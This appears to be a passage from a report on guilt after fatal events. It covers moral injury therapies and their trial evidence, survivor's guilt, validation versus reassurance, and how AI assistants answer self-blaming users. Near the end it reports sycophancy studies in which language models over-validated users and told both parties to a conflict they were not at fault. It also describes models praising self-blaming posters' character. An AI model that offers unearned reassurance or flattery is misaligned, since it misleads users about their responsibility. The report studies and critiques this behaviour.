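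Burkman and colleagues describe how a veteran who believes he is bad can push his family away or harm himself, then treat that behaviour as further proof that he is bad. *Treating Moral Injury* (Angelo, 2026) reports Maguen's account of veterans who withdrew from relationships and used drugs or alcohol for years because they felt they did not deserve to be happy. Part of the therapist's job is to point out this cycle, so that the veteran stops treating the harm caused by his guilt as proof that he is bad.

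### An imagined conversation, then acceptance

Many patients have never heard what anyone they respect thinks of what they did. In Adaptive Disclosure, the patient chooses a compassionate person whose moral judgement they trust, perhaps a relative, and imagines telling them everything. The patient then says aloud how they think that person would reply.

Litz and colleagues say that when the patient has done wrong, the imagined person commonly replies with alarm and disappointment, but also recommends repairing the damage and reminds the patient of the good they have done and can still do. They compare the exercise to a secular confession. Murray and Ehlers have used a similar exercise and found it helpful, particularly for patients who judge themselves harshly, so the two camps agree on this technique.

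Asking a patient to imagine what someone they knew, such as a grandmother, would say to them probably works because the patient supplies the words. The patient has to find something she would really have said, while a therapist who says "your grandmother would forgive you" is guessing about a stranger.

Acceptance comes last, for any guilt that remains. The therapist and patient discuss what harm self-punishment does and whom it benefits, and often conclude that it benefits nobody. They then look for a better way to act on the responsibility. Tania wrote a letter to Queenie's mother that she did not send, and later worked on a campaign to raise awareness of sepsis.

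Towards the end of her therapy, Tania went back to the hospital and spoke to a nurse who had been at the resuscitation. The nurse told her that none of the staff held her responsible. Sussman's point about the bereaved family, that it matters who gives the answer, also seems to apply to colleagues who were present.

Tania recovered, finished her training and was applying for consultant posts when her therapist last heard from her. Murray and Ehlers chose this single case to illustrate their method, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally evaluated the method for moral injury.

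### What the trials found

Three other treatments have been through larger randomised trials, all with US veterans.

| Treatment | Participants | Sessions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction | 145 with guilt about a deployment | 6 of 90 minutes | Supportive care |
| Enhanced Adaptive Disclosure | 174 with PTSD linked to loss or moral injury | 12 of up to 90 minutes | Present-centred therapy |
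| Impact of Killing | 100 with PTSD and distress about killing or feeling responsible for a death | 10 of 60 to 90 minutes | Present-centred therapy |

Supportive care offers the common elements of therapy, such as a sympathetic listener, without working specifically on guilt. Present-centred therapy adds practical problem-solving about the patient's current life. In the Adaptive Disclosure trial, therapists providing it were not allowed to discuss the traumatic event. Both are hard for a treatment to outperform, because being listened to every week itself helps people.

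Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction teaches veterans about guilt and shame, examines the thoughts behind their guilt, and then helps them act on the values they feel they violated. The Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs funded a trial comparing it with supportive care and described the results in *Healing from Traumatic Events by Targeting Feelings of Guilt* (2022). Guilt, PTSD and depression fell more with the treatment than with supportive care. Half of the treated veterans no longer had PTSD afterwards, compared with fewer than 20% of those who received supportive care. Shame improved in both groups, and quality of life did not change.

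Another analysis of the same trial, *Reduction in reintegration stress among post-9/11 Veterans*, looked at the strain of returning to civilian life. It reports the difference between the groups in standard deviations (*d*), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The difference was 0.11 when therapy ended, 0.37 three months later and 0.57 at six months. The benefit may have grown because people need time to rebuild a life after their guilt eases.

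In that trial, changes in veterans' beliefs about their guilt statistically accounted for part of the drop in PTSD symptoms, while changes in how much they avoided reminders did not. This is the best support in these trials for working on beliefs, though it doesn't show that the beliefs that changed were false.

Enhanced Adaptive Disclosure adds letter-writing, compassion meditation and more homework to the original therapy. Litz and colleagues compared it with present-centred therapy, measuring daily functioning with the Sheehan Disability Scale. People rate from 0 to 10 how far their symptoms disrupt work, social life and family life, for a maximum total of 30. Both groups started at about 20. Among those assessed after treatment, the average was 9.8 with Enhanced Adaptive Disclosure and 14.0 with present-centred therapy. By the trial's criteria, 57% had probably recovered on this scale,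 compared with 36%.

The published effect size for that difference is only 0.15, which looks tiny beside a gap of more than four points. The reason is the formula. Litz and colleagues converted a test statistic, *t*, into *d*, and the standard conversion divides by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which grow with the number of measurements:

*d* = 2*t* / √df = 2 × 2.92 / √1,510 = 0.15

Veterans filled in the Sheehan scale before every session, which produced many measurements. Directly comparing the two averages after treatment gives a *d* of 0.60. That figure is too high in a different way, because it leaves out everyone who missed the assessment. The real benefit was probably in between. Clinicians rated PTSD symptoms only four times, and the published effect on those symptoms is 0.39.

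Litz and colleagues report that the advantage did not persist at follow-up. However, they tested whether the two groups changed at different rates after therapy ended, and finding no difference is also what one would expect if the advantage had persisted. Among the 75 veterans who completed the Sheehan scale at six months, the gap was still 4.4 points, but about half of all participants missed that assessment, so it is unclear whether the advantage lasted. The same therapists also delivered both treatments, and they may have put more effort into the one that let them talk about the trauma.

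Of the three trials, the Impact of Killing trial had the participants most like the users in this report, because all of them had killed someone or felt responsible for a death. Some were medics who had been unable to save a patient. *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, August 2026) reports that veterans who had Impact of Killing improved by 3.5 points more on the Sheehan scale than those who had present-centred therapy, a *d* of about 0.5. Both groups improved on the WHOQOL-BREF, a World Health Organization quality-of-life questionnaire, with no significant difference between them.

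The paper lists both scales as primary outcomes, the measures by which the researchers would judge the treatment. The trial's public registry record, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces, lists only the WHOQOL-BREF as primary. Its one secondary outcome is a clinician's interview about PTSD symptoms, and the Sheehan scale is in neither category. So on the only measure registered as primary, Impact of Killing did no better than the comparison after treatment. An earlier copy of the record, VA Office of Research and Development's *A Novel Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment for Veterans With Moral Injury*, lists the same two outcomes.

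The Sheehan result still has some value. The registered aim was to improve psychosocial functioning, which both scales measure. With two primary outcomes, a common correction requires a *p*-value below 0.025, and the Sheehan result meets that at 0.02. But researchers register outcomes in advance so that they can't pick the measure with the best result afterwards, and a reader who sees only the paper would have more confidence in this result than the registry record justifies.

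Maguen and colleagues also found greater improvement in PTSD and moral injury symptoms, and Angelo adds that the PTSD gains lasted six months. Both describe these improvements as reported by the veterans. The veterans knew which therapy they had received, but the clinicians who interviewed them did not, so the interviews would be the stronger test.

Ninety-eight of the 100 veterans in this trial were men, as were about 94% in the guilt reduction trial and 78% in the Adaptive Disclosure trial. The Impact of Killing trial was open only to veterans who had already started or finished a standard PTSD therapy. It excluded those with recent suicidal behaviour, but not those with long-standing suicidal thoughts. Maguen told Angelo that researchers still need to find out whether such treatments reduce the risk of suicide. A bereaved mother who has never seen a therapist, or a driver who tried to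 kill himself last week, differs greatly from the people in these trials.

In the Adaptive Disclosure trial, veterans in present-centred therapy improved by about six points on the Sheehan scale without discussing what they had done, while those in Adaptive Disclosure improved by nearly eleven. Some of the improvement may be due to the passage of time, since the trial had no untreated group for comparison. Still, the result suggests that people can get useful help with sleep, work or family before they are ready to discuss the harm they caused.

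### What carries over to a single chat

Nobody has tested the components of these therapies separately to find out which ones help. Murray and Ehlers call for such studies of their own method, and Litz and colleagues leave the same question open about theirs. Choosing techniques for an AI assistant therefore depends on judging how each one works and what it requires.

Questions carry over well from therapy to chat, provided the assistant asks them to find something out. "What did you see that evening, and had anyone told you what to watch for?" could bring out facts in the parent's favour or a doctor's warning that the parent ignored. "But you couldn't have known, could you?" only offers reassurance. A therapist can ask twenty questions in an hour, but a string of them in a chat would feel like an interrogation, so one or two is enough.

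An assistant can also help with context by explaining hindsight bias, or by telling someone who felt numb at the scene that this is common. It cannot supply the kind of evidence the hospital report gave Tania, but it can ask whether there has been an inquest, a police investigation or a hospital review, and suggest reading the findings with someone else present. Without such evidence it should leave percentages out, because a figure like 20% would be a guess presented as a calculation.

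The distinction between act and character may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it doesn't depend on facts the assistant lacks. An assistant can remind both drivers that one act is limited evidence about a whole person, without deciding how much either is to blame. It can't tell them that they are good people, because it doesn't know that.

None of this suits the person who feels certain of having hit someone last night, because it would treat the collision as real.

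An assistant can use only part of the imagined conversation from therapy. It can ask what someone the user trusts would say to them, but it should not offer to play that person or the person who died. A language model would be inventing the reply, which in therapy comes from the patient's own knowledge of someone they loved.

Reliving the memory should be left to therapy. Therapists using cognitive therapy for PTSD ask patients to return to the worst moments of an event, then to hold each one in mind while recalling something they have since learned that makes it less damning. This can bring on intense shame, so when a patient is very ashamed, Murray and Ehlers may find some of this corrective information before asking for a detailed account. An assistant that asks for every detail of what happened would begin the painful part of the treatment without the corrective information that should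 follow. If a user wants to describe what they saw, the assistant can listen without pressing for more.

The long relationship with a therapist doesn't carry over to a chat with an AI assistant either. The physical setting may matter less than one would expect, since Burkman and colleagues moved the Impact of Killing trial almost entirely to video during the pandemic. But each veteran still had ten sessions with a trained therapist, who used the first to plan how to keep the veteran safe if strong emotions came up. In the review by Williamson and colleagues, the closest thing to help without a therapist is a six-hour workbook on self-forgiveness. University students who had wronged someone condemned themselves less after using it, which is encouraging, but six hours of structured exercises is much more than a chat provides.

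Therapists who do this work also have supervisors. Hearing what a patient has done can disturb a therapist or offend their morals, and Murray and Ehlers advise therapists to take those reactions to supervision so that the patient doesn't have to deal with them. In the Adaptive Disclosure trial, therapists had weekly supervision, and an expert checked a sample of their recorded sessions. If a therapist excused too much or pressed too hard, someone could notice, and the therapist could correct the mistake at the next session. When an assistant makes the same mistake, usually only the user sees it, and a user who already expects condemnation may believe what the assistant said.

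## Survivor's guilt

Treatments for moral injury usually start from something the patient did or failed to do. A passenger who survived a boat sinking may feel guilty even without such an act or failure to examine.

*Survivor Guilt* (Murray, Pethania and Medin, 2021) adopts a distinction from Matsakis's 1999 self-help book. "Content" guilt is the belief that something the survivor did or didn't do led to a death. "Existential" guilt is guilt at being alive, which people can feel even when they know they weren't to blame.

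Suppose the boat survivor was holding a man's wrist in the water, lost their grip, and now thinks that holding on harder would have saved him. That is content guilt, and "there was nothing you could have done" at least addresses it. If a coastguard report finds that nobody could have held on in that sea, that finding may help a great deal.

Now suppose the survivor happened to be on deck when the boat rolled, and everyone who drowned was below. This survivor already knows that nobody on deck could have reached the others, but it hurts to be alive when they are dead. Telling the survivor "you couldn't have prevented it" doesn't help, because they never claimed otherwise. It may even make things worse by implying that they lived by luck, which is what feels unfair to them.

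After the South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in 2014, MyJoyOnline published an interview with Shin Young Ja, a 71-year-old passenger in hospital with a broken back. "How could it be that an old woman like me survived," she asked, when so many young people were still inside. She did not suggest that she could have saved any of them. Staff of the medical charity MSF likewise heard many survivors of a shipwreck at Lampedusa wonder why they were the ones who had made it. The staff describe welcoming these feelings and trying to make them easier to bear and understand.

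### How common it is

Rates depend heavily on whom researchers ask.

| Group | Share reporting survivor's guilt |
|---|---|
| UK trauma clinic patients who had survived an event in which others died | 90% |
| Survivors of the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, 30 months later | 61% |
| Lung cancer survivors | 55% |
| US veterans of Vietnam | 46% |
| Nigerian army veterans in hospital | 38% |
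| Survivors of the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, ten years later | 36% |

Murray's *Survivor Guilt in a Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder clinic sample* reports the highest figure, based on 18 months of assessments at a specialist service in London. Of 78 patients, 30 had survived an event in which others died, and 27 of those 30 said they had felt guilty or ashamed about surviving. Everyone assessed had a provisional diagnosis of PTSD, which Murray thinks may explain why the rate is higher than elsewhere. The 27 include anyone who reported only mild guilt. With only 30 survivors, the true rate among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. An assistant can honestly tell a survivor that many people feel this way, but it shouldn't say that nine in ten do.

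The Piper Alpha figure is 12 of 33 men. Murray and colleagues give 31% for the same disaster, which appears to be a slip. Twenty-three of the 33 recalled feeling this guilt soon after the disaster, so for many of them it had gone ten years later. Eleven still felt at ten years that they should have done better, which is closer to content guilt.

### Whether the two kinds of guilt are separate

Someone who has been through a battle or a shipwreck can easily feel both kinds of guilt, which raises the question of whether the distinction matters in practice. Esquillo, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Action-guilt, survivor-guilt, and depression in combat-related PTSD*, studied this in 61 US veterans. They use "action-guilt" to mean guilt over something done or left undone. Clinicians asked about each kind separately and recorded how often and how strongly the veteran felt it.

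Action-guilt and survivor's guilt each predicted the severity of PTSD even with the other held constant. Their standardised coefficients were 0.36 and 0.24, so a veteran one standard deviation higher on action-guilt scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on PTSD. The published figures also imply that the two kinds of guilt were only weakly correlated, at slightly under 0.2, which is good support for treating them separately.

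The result for depression is less certain. Esquillo and colleagues conclude that only action-guilt has an independent link with depression, because its coefficient (0.37) was statistically significant and the coefficient for survivor's guilt (0.20) was not. But the difference between the two is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.19 calculated from the published figures, so it could easily be due to chance.

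Other studies don't settle the question. Murray found no significant link between survivor's guilt and depression, but studied only 30 survivors. Kızılpınar and Kılıç-Demir (2025), in *Survivor Guilt as a Mediator Between Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Pessimism Schema*, found a correlation of 0.51 among 127 survivors of the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. However, one of their three questions asked about feeling responsible for the earthquake's consequences, so their score mixes the two kinds of guilt. All three studies measured guilt and depression at a single time, and depression can cause guilt as well as result from it. An assistant therefore has no grounds to assume that a survivor who feels guilty, but not about anything specific, is less likely to be depressed.

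### The inequity model

Murray and colleagues explain existential guilt with an older idea about fairness. People who get more than their share tend to feel guilty, and the guilt prompts them to even things up, which keeps the relationship going. Someone who wins a bonus that a friend deserved just as much may insist on paying for dinner. A survivor has received much more and can't repay the person who died.

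On this account, the guilt starts with a judgement of unjust inequity, in which survivors believe they benefited without deserving to. They may think that the dead person deserved life more, that they lived because that person died, or that the world is unfair. Murray and colleagues expect the judgement to be more likely when many people died and when the survivor had no better chance of living than those who died. They also expect it to be more likely in people who already thought poorly of themselves or firmly believed that people get what they deserve. The sinking of a boat could easily meet the first two conditions.

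Survivors then try to restore the balance. Some do good works, some feel they should make more of their lives, and some want revenge on whoever caused the deaths, but none of it seems enough. Survivors also ruminate, either on what they might have done differently or on questions like "why them and not me?" The answer is often chance, but survivors can accept that and still not feel that it answers the question.

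Survivors also have recurring images. The boat survivor might see bodies in the water, the last time they saw a friend alive, or a scene they never witnessed, such as the friend dying below deck. The guilt and the images trigger each other. Some survivors also come to believe that they owe the dead their guilt, as a punishment for living or as a way of remembering them, which gives them a reason to resist feeling better.

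Much of this comes from Pethania's interviews with six survivors in therapy for PTSD. All six described wanting to make up for having lived and searching for a meaning in it. The interviews show that survivors can respond in these ways, but not that these responses keep the guilt going. *Enhancing your delivery of cognitive therapy for PTSD*, an editorial by Murray's colleagues, describes them only as "candidate" processes. A finding from the Turkish earthquake also fits this account poorly, because guilt tended to be stronger in people whose own homes had been destroyed, though they had fared worse than many of their neighbours. This may be because they were closer to the deaths, in which case closeness would matter as well as unfairness.

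### Matching the treatment to the belief

As with moral injury, therapists first normalise the guilt, in this case as a sign of concern for other people. This starts to counter the thought "I feel guilty, so I must have done something wrong." For content guilt, they then address hindsight bias and use responsibility pie charts, as they do with other guilt after trauma.

For existential guilt, Murray and colleagues look closely at what decided who lived. A survivor may have happened to sit in a different carriage of a train that crashed, or had orders to search a different building from the one that was mined. They point out that in most tragedies one person's death did not spare another's life. But when a passenger took the last life jacket, someone else may have died for lack of one, so an assistant shouldn't tell every survivor that nobody died in their place.

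If a patient thinks that the dead person deserved life more, the therapist might ask whether they would judge another survivor that way. The therapist might also ask whether the other person would deserve to feel guilty if they had lived and the patient had died. One patient kept picturing his dead friend's children crying at the funeral. He took the image to mean that he should have died instead, because he had no children and fewer people would have missed him.

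Patients often accept the reasoning without feeling any different, so therapists also work with the memory itself. One man survived when a migrant boat sank in the Mediterranean, killing many people, including his father. In therapy he learned to bring two thoughts into the worst moments of the memory. One was that everyone on board had known the risk, and the other was that his father would be happy he had survived and reached Europe, but neither addressed whether he could have saved his father.

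To treat rumination, the therapist and patient examine what the patient achieves by going over the event. They usually find that it helps neither the patient nor the person who died, and the patient practises doing something else when the rumination starts.

Jack's therapy dealt with his belief that he owed guilt to his brother, who had died. Jack thought that feeling less guilty would make the death matter less. He and his therapist discussed whether he needed guilt to remember someone he loved, and concluded that he would miss and love his brother just as much without it. Jack imagined talking this over with his brother, who would not have wanted him to feel guilty. Jack and his therapist also noticed that his unhappiness was causing his parents more pain.

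Jack wrote his brother a letter about how much he loved him and left it at the grave. He and his parents agreed to spend each of his brother's birthdays together, telling stories about him. He now had other ways to remember his brother, so he no longer needed the guilt to do so. As the belief weakened, he returned to parts of his life he had been avoiding, including relationships, his career and having fun.

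Murray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the model or tested the whole approach as a treatment. One small study has tested a single technique, imagery rescripting, in which patients call up a distressing mental image and then change it. In *Treatment of Survivor Guilt after Trauma using Imagery Rescripting*, Murray, Medin and Brown recruited 14 people already in therapy for PTSD, and 13 finished. In the first session, participants described an image linked to their guilt. In the second, they changed it however they liked, for instance by visiting the dead person in an afterlife.

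Average ratings of guilt, distress and the belief behind the image fell only slightly during the first session, but fell from about 80 out of 100 to 67 during the second. A weekly measure of survivor's guilt did not change, however, and only seven of the 13 participants improved reliably. There was no control group, and everyone had the sessions in the same order. Five of the seven who improved had mainly existential guilt, while five of the six who didn't had mainly content guilt. This is consistent with the two kinds needing different treatment, but with 13 people it could be luck.

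### Why making up for it may not help

A drinking driver who makes amends is responding to a real wrong, whereas the boat survivor who was on deck owes nobody anything for having lived. Murray and colleagues suspect that encouraging such a survivor to repair the imbalance may prolong the guilt, because it confirms their belief that they owe something. Since nothing a survivor does can equal a life, they can never do enough.

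The evidence on whether trying to make up for surviving eases guilt is thin and mixed. Two of the six people Pethania interviewed were trying to do this, one by setting up a charity for other survivors and the other by training for a caring profession. Both ruminated less than the others but still felt guilty. But one veteran's guilt eased after he set up a scholarship fund in a dead friend's name. Guilt can also lead people to do a lot of good, as when survivors of bushfires in Australia took in people who had lost their homes.

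Murray and colleagues would work on the belief first and then encourage activities the person finds meaningful, without presenting them as a way to make up for having survived. A survivor might teach children to swim because they care about it, or because they feel they owe six lives. An assistant has no reason to discourage the lessons in either case, but it can ask the survivor what would count as having done enough. It shouldn't suggest that the survivor "live for them too", which people often say kindly but which can sound like a demand to someone who already feels indebted to the dead.

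### Two replies to the boat survivor

Suppose the survivor writes that six people drowned below deck, that nobody could have reached them, and that they can't understand why they are the one who got to come home. This reply misses the point:

> Please don't blame yourself. There was nothing you could have done. You've been given a second chance, so make the most of it for them.

The survivor has already said that nobody could have reached the others, and the last sentence gives them a debt to pay. A better reply would be:

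> I'm so sorry. You know you couldn't have reached them, and it still feels wrong that you came home and they didn't. I can't tell you why it was you. A lot of people who live through something like this feel guilty for being alive, and that guilt doesn't mean you did something wrong. Is there someone from the boat you keep thinking about?

The question also lets the survivor mention something they haven't said yet, such as that they couldn't keep hold of someone's wrist. If they do, the assistant should ask about that before saying more about luck.

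## Validation and reassurance

The better reply to the boat survivor said that many people in that position feel guilty for being alive. This is validation, which shows that a feeling makes sense without agreeing with the conclusion the person draws from it. The reply also said that the guilt doesn't mean the survivor did something wrong. This is reassurance, which is meant to remove a self-accusation. An assistant can honestly offer the survivor both, but it can't reassure the drinking driver in this way because the driver's self-accusation is true.

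### The feeling, the reasons and the verdict

When a driver writes "I killed a child and it's my fault", an assistant could agree with the feeling, the reasons behind it, or the verdict "I am to blame".

| What the reply affirms | To the sober driver | To the driver who had been drinking |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling | "Of course you keep seeing it." | "Of course you keep seeing it." |
| The reasons | "Yes, it was your car that hit him." | "Yes, you had been drinking, and you drove." |
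| The verdict | "You are to blame" would be false | "You are to blame" would be true |

When a driver feels guilty about a crash, an assistant can affirm the feeling before it knows the details, because the same words are suitable whether or not the driver was sober. It needs to assess each reason for the guilt separately. A sober driver who says "My car hit him, and I should have seen him coming" is right about the first part but probably wrong about the second. A parent who feels guilty for waiting until morning to seek help did wait, but may be wrong about how clear the signs were, so the assistant should not judge that until the parent has said more.

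Everyday phrases make no distinction between whether guilt is a natural feeling, whether the person is to blame, and whether they caused the harm. "You're right to feel that way" may only mean that the feeling is natural, but a driver who already thinks of themselves as a killer can hear it as confirmation that they are to blame. "You shouldn't feel guilty" seems to deny all three, including that their car was involved.

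### Linehan's six levels

In 1997, Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people with overwhelming emotions, set out six levels of validation, each requiring more of the listener than the one before. The examples here use the case of the sober driver.

| Level | What the listener does | What an assistant could do or write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | Respond to the details in the message, with no stock paragraph about grief |
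| 2 | Reflects back accurately | "He ran out, you braked, and you couldn't stop in time." |
| 3 | Names something unspoken | "I wonder if it feels wrong even to ask for help with this." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by the person's history or biology | "After a shock like that, people often relive it for weeks." |
| 5 | Says the reaction makes sense in the present situation | "A child has died. Most people in your place would be in anguish." |
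| 6 | Treats the person as an equal who can bear the truth | "I can't make this all right, and I won't pretend to." |

Level 3, guessing at feelings the user hasn't stated, is risky in a chat because an assistant can't see a wrong guess in the user's face, as a therapist can. It has only the next message, if there is one, so it should offer the guess tentatively and drop it if the user doesn't take it up. At Level 6, Linehan wanted therapists to respond as real people instead of hiding behind a professional manner. An assistant can be plain and direct, but it shouldn't write as if it had been through a fatal accident itself.

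The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters most for guilt. At level 4 the listener says only that a reaction has understandable causes, while at level 5 the listener says that it fits the facts. An assistant can validate the sober driver's horror at level 5, but the thought "I am a murderer" only at level 4, because it doesn't fit the facts even though it is easy to see how someone who keeps picturing the child would arrive at it.

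A user who feels certain they hit someone last night needs the same care. Linehan's rule was to validate what is valid and leave the rest alone. An assistant can say that the fear has causes, but saying that anyone would be frightened after what happened would imply that something did happen.

### Whether validation helps

Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave people stressful mental arithmetic and varied whether an experimenter validated or invalidated the feelings they reported. Those who were invalidated had more negative emotion, faster heart rates and higher skin conductance, a measure of sweating, than those who were validated. Vangronsveld and Linton (2012) interviewed nurses with back pain in either a validating or an invalidating way, and the validated nurses were more satisfied with the interview.

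Doing arithmetic is much less stressful than having killed someone, so these experiments support only a modest conclusion. They also compare validation with invalidation rather than with simply listening, so they are better evidence that telling people their feelings are out of place does harm than that validation helps. Satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit because people also enjoy hearing things that are untrue.

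### What psychological first aid tells helpers to say

Psychological first aid is a set of guidelines for helping people in the hours and days after a disaster. It suits an assistant better than a therapy manual does in one respect, because it is designed for brief contact between strangers, often without a therapist present.

The World Health Organization and two aid organisations published a guide for field workers in 2011. It advises helpers to acknowledge the person's feelings and losses, for instance by saying "I'm so sorry", and to admit what they don't know. It also advises them not to press anyone to tell their story or to judge what the person did or failed to do. The guide warns against false reassurance and against saying "You shouldn't feel that way" or "You should feel lucky you survived."

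A 2006 guide from the US National Child Traumatic Stress Network and the National Center for PTSD advises against telling bereaved people "I know how you feel" or "You did everything you could". Friends are likely to tell the parent the latter. But when survivors blame themselves, the guide suggests telling them that believing they are at fault doesn't make it true, and asking what they would say to a friend who talked about themselves that way.

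The two pieces of advice are compatible. An assistant that says "You did everything you could" is claiming to know what the parent did that night. If it says "Believing it doesn't make it true", it claims only that feeling guilty doesn't prove guilt, without saying what happened. But the second line was meant for disaster survivors, few of whom caused the disaster. If an assistant said it to the drinking driver, it would be logically correct but would misleadingly suggest that the driver may not be to blame.

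Both guides are based mainly on the judgement of experienced helpers, since researchers have run few trials of psychological first aid. Their wording is still a sensible default, because a helper who uses it claims very little that could turn out to be false.

### For and against reassurance

The simplest argument for telling someone "it was not your fault" is that it may be true. If a sober driver did nothing wrong, an assistant that avoids saying so withholds something the driver badly needs to hear. Reassurance also relieves pain, at least for a time, and relief may be what matters on the night after a crash. Isolated people rarely hear reassurance, and someone who has told nobody about the accident has had no chance to learn what another person would think of it.

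The first objection to reassurance is that the assistant may have no grounds for it. Both drivers can open with the same sentence, so a reply that absolves the user would clear both of blame.

Reassurance can also end the conversation too soon. Suppose the driver who hit the child was sober and within the speed limit, but had glanced at a phone and hasn't said so yet. If the assistant has just written that none of this was the driver's fault, mentioning the phone means giving up that comfort and correcting the assistant. Many people would keep quiet, and they would get nothing from the reassurance because they would know it rested on an incomplete account.

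Reassurance can also sound like dismissal. Maryann Gray still struggled with her accident after hearing that she was not at fault, and the support she received in 2003 came from people who had heard her story first. Her experience is a reason to let users describe what happened before telling them how to interpret it, though one case can't prove that the order matters.

### When "it was not your fault" is warranted

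An assistant has good grounds to say it when all of these hold:

- The user has described what they did and what they knew at the time, or has reported what an investigation found.
- Nothing in that account suggests a failure of care, such as drink, a phone or a warning they ignored.
- The reply states its basis, for example "from what you've described".
- The reply also acknowledges the feeling and the user's part in what happened.
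- The user isn't asking for the same assurance over and over.

The sober driver can meet all five. A reply might read:

> I'm so sorry. A child died, and you were driving the car, and nothing I write changes that. From what you've described, you were sober, under the speed limit and watching the road, and he ran out too late for you to stop. I don't see anything you did wrong. Is there a moment you keep going back to?

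The closing question gives the driver a chance to mention a phone, if there was one. "From what you've described" works better than "if that's what happened". Both phrases make the judgement depend on the driver's account, but a person who already suspects themselves will hear the "if" as disbelief.

The parent doesn't yet meet the conditions for this reassurance, because the assistant still has to ask what the parent knew that evening. The driver who had been drinking can't meet them. For the boat survivor who was on deck, the reassurance is true but irrelevant. If the assistant offered it to the person who is certain there was an accident last night, it would be accepting that the accident happened.

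Withholding reassurance can also do harm. If the sober driver describes everything that happened, asks "did I do something wrong?", and gets only sympathy and a helpline number, the driver may reasonably conclude that the answer is yes.

### How language models respond

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for social sycophancy, which the paper defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. It measured how 11 language models reply to people who ask for personal advice. On 3,027 open-ended questions, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people who had answered the same questions.

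That gap is hard to interpret. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), defined emotional validation as language that reassures the user and offers empathy "without critique". "That sounds terrible, I'm so sorry" and "you did nothing wrong" can both fit that definition, so the 72% doesn't show how often models wrongly tell users they are blameless. The 22% isn't a target either. One of the human answers tells a married woman with a baby, who wants more confidence in making friends, to join a group for mothers, and offers no comfort. That is fine for her question, but it would be a strange example to follow when answering someone who has killed a child. Cheng and colleagues say that the ideal behaviour is an open question.

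They also tested whether models' verdicts depend on who tells the story. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where readers had sided with the poster. A model then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. In 48% of the pairs, on average, the tested models told both people that they were not in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. A user learns very little from reassurance that the other person would also have received. Such reassurance may also do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

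Training may be part of the cause. Developers train models on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. In three such datasets, 38% of the preferred replies to advice questions were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training could amplify it.

Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating where appropriate, but the models cut validation from almost every reply or from almost none. An instruction that separates feelings, reasons and verdicts might work better, though nobody appears to have tried one. All 11 models tested are now more than a year old, so the exact rates will have changed.

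### What models do when users blame themselves

A model that tends to agree with its users might also agree with those who blame themselves. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested something close to this with seven openly available models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The experiment used 100 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. One copy of a model played the poster and revealed the story one fact at a time, while another copy acted as adviser. The poster spoke in a neutral, self-blaming or defensive style, but the facts stayed the same. A separate model then graded the adviser's replies on the 14 posts where Reddit readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong.

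These posters really were at fault, but when they blamed themselves, advisers argued against the self-blame in 6% to 20% of turns, depending on the model. When posters were neutral or defensive, the rate never exceeded 5%. Some of that difference is automatic, because defensive posters express no self-blame to argue against. Praise for the poster's character is a fairer comparison, and it was also most common with self-blaming posters. It appeared in 19% of turns with them, compared with 13% with neutral posters and 7% with defensive ones.

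Samanta and colleagues give an example of unearned reassurance in which a poster apologises for texting someone in the middle of the night, and the smallest Llama model replies that the poster did nothing wrong. The exchange is muddled because the simulated poster speaks as though the adviser were the person who got the text, and the adviser answers in that role. The reply therefore reads more like forgiveness from the injured party than a judgement, and no assistant has the standing to give that forgiveness.

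By contrast, the largest model, Llama 70B, sometimes seemed to agree with posters who blamed themselves. When a brewery worker admitted feeling bad about taking home damaged cans against the boss's orders, the model answered that "deep down" the worker knew it wasn't entirely right, and that the boss had a valid reason for the ban. Across the at-fault posts, the model's final probability that the poster was in the wrong averaged 51% when the poster was self-blaming and 36% when the poster was neutral. It also seemed to flatter self-blaming posters, praising their character in 32% of turns, more than any other model did.

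The 86 posts whose writers were not at fault are more relevant to the sober driver. For these posts, switching from a neutral to a self-blaming style moved each model's final estimate of fault by no more than five percentage points. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that an unfounded self-accusation doesn't easily persuade a model. However, Samanta and colleagues graded the wording of replies only for the at-fault posts, so their study doesn't show how a model speaks to an innocent person who feels guilty. The posts also involved matters far less serious than a death, such as late-night texts and stolen beer, and the advisers were told not to simply agree with the user.

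### When the same reassurance has to be repeated

Reassurance can be true and well founded and still do harm, if the person needs it again an hour later. This is the likely situation of the user who feels certain of having hit someone. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) consists of obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts, urges or images, and compulsions, which are things people do to reduce the distress these cause. The user's night might go like this:

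1. On the way home a thought arrives: "What if I hit someone?"
2. It brings such dread that it feels like a memory.
3. The user drives back to look, searches the local news and asks an assistant.
4. The assistant answers that nothing suggests an accident, and the dread falls.
5. Because asking brought relief, asking seems to have been necessary. A gap in the answer soon appears ("What if they crawled off the road?") and the user asks again.

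Barkhuff (2026) explains in *Reassurance Robots* that compulsions tend to bring temporary relief but make the disorder worse in the long run. What clinicians call accommodation, in which family or friends supply the reassurance, tends to do the same.

Confessing can be a compulsion. The person tells someone about something bad they did, or suspect they did, to hear that it was acceptable. Then they remember a detail they left out, feel that the earlier reassurance no longer counts, and feel they have to confess again. This is awkward for an assistant because a compulsive confession can begin with the same words as a genuine disclosure of guilt.

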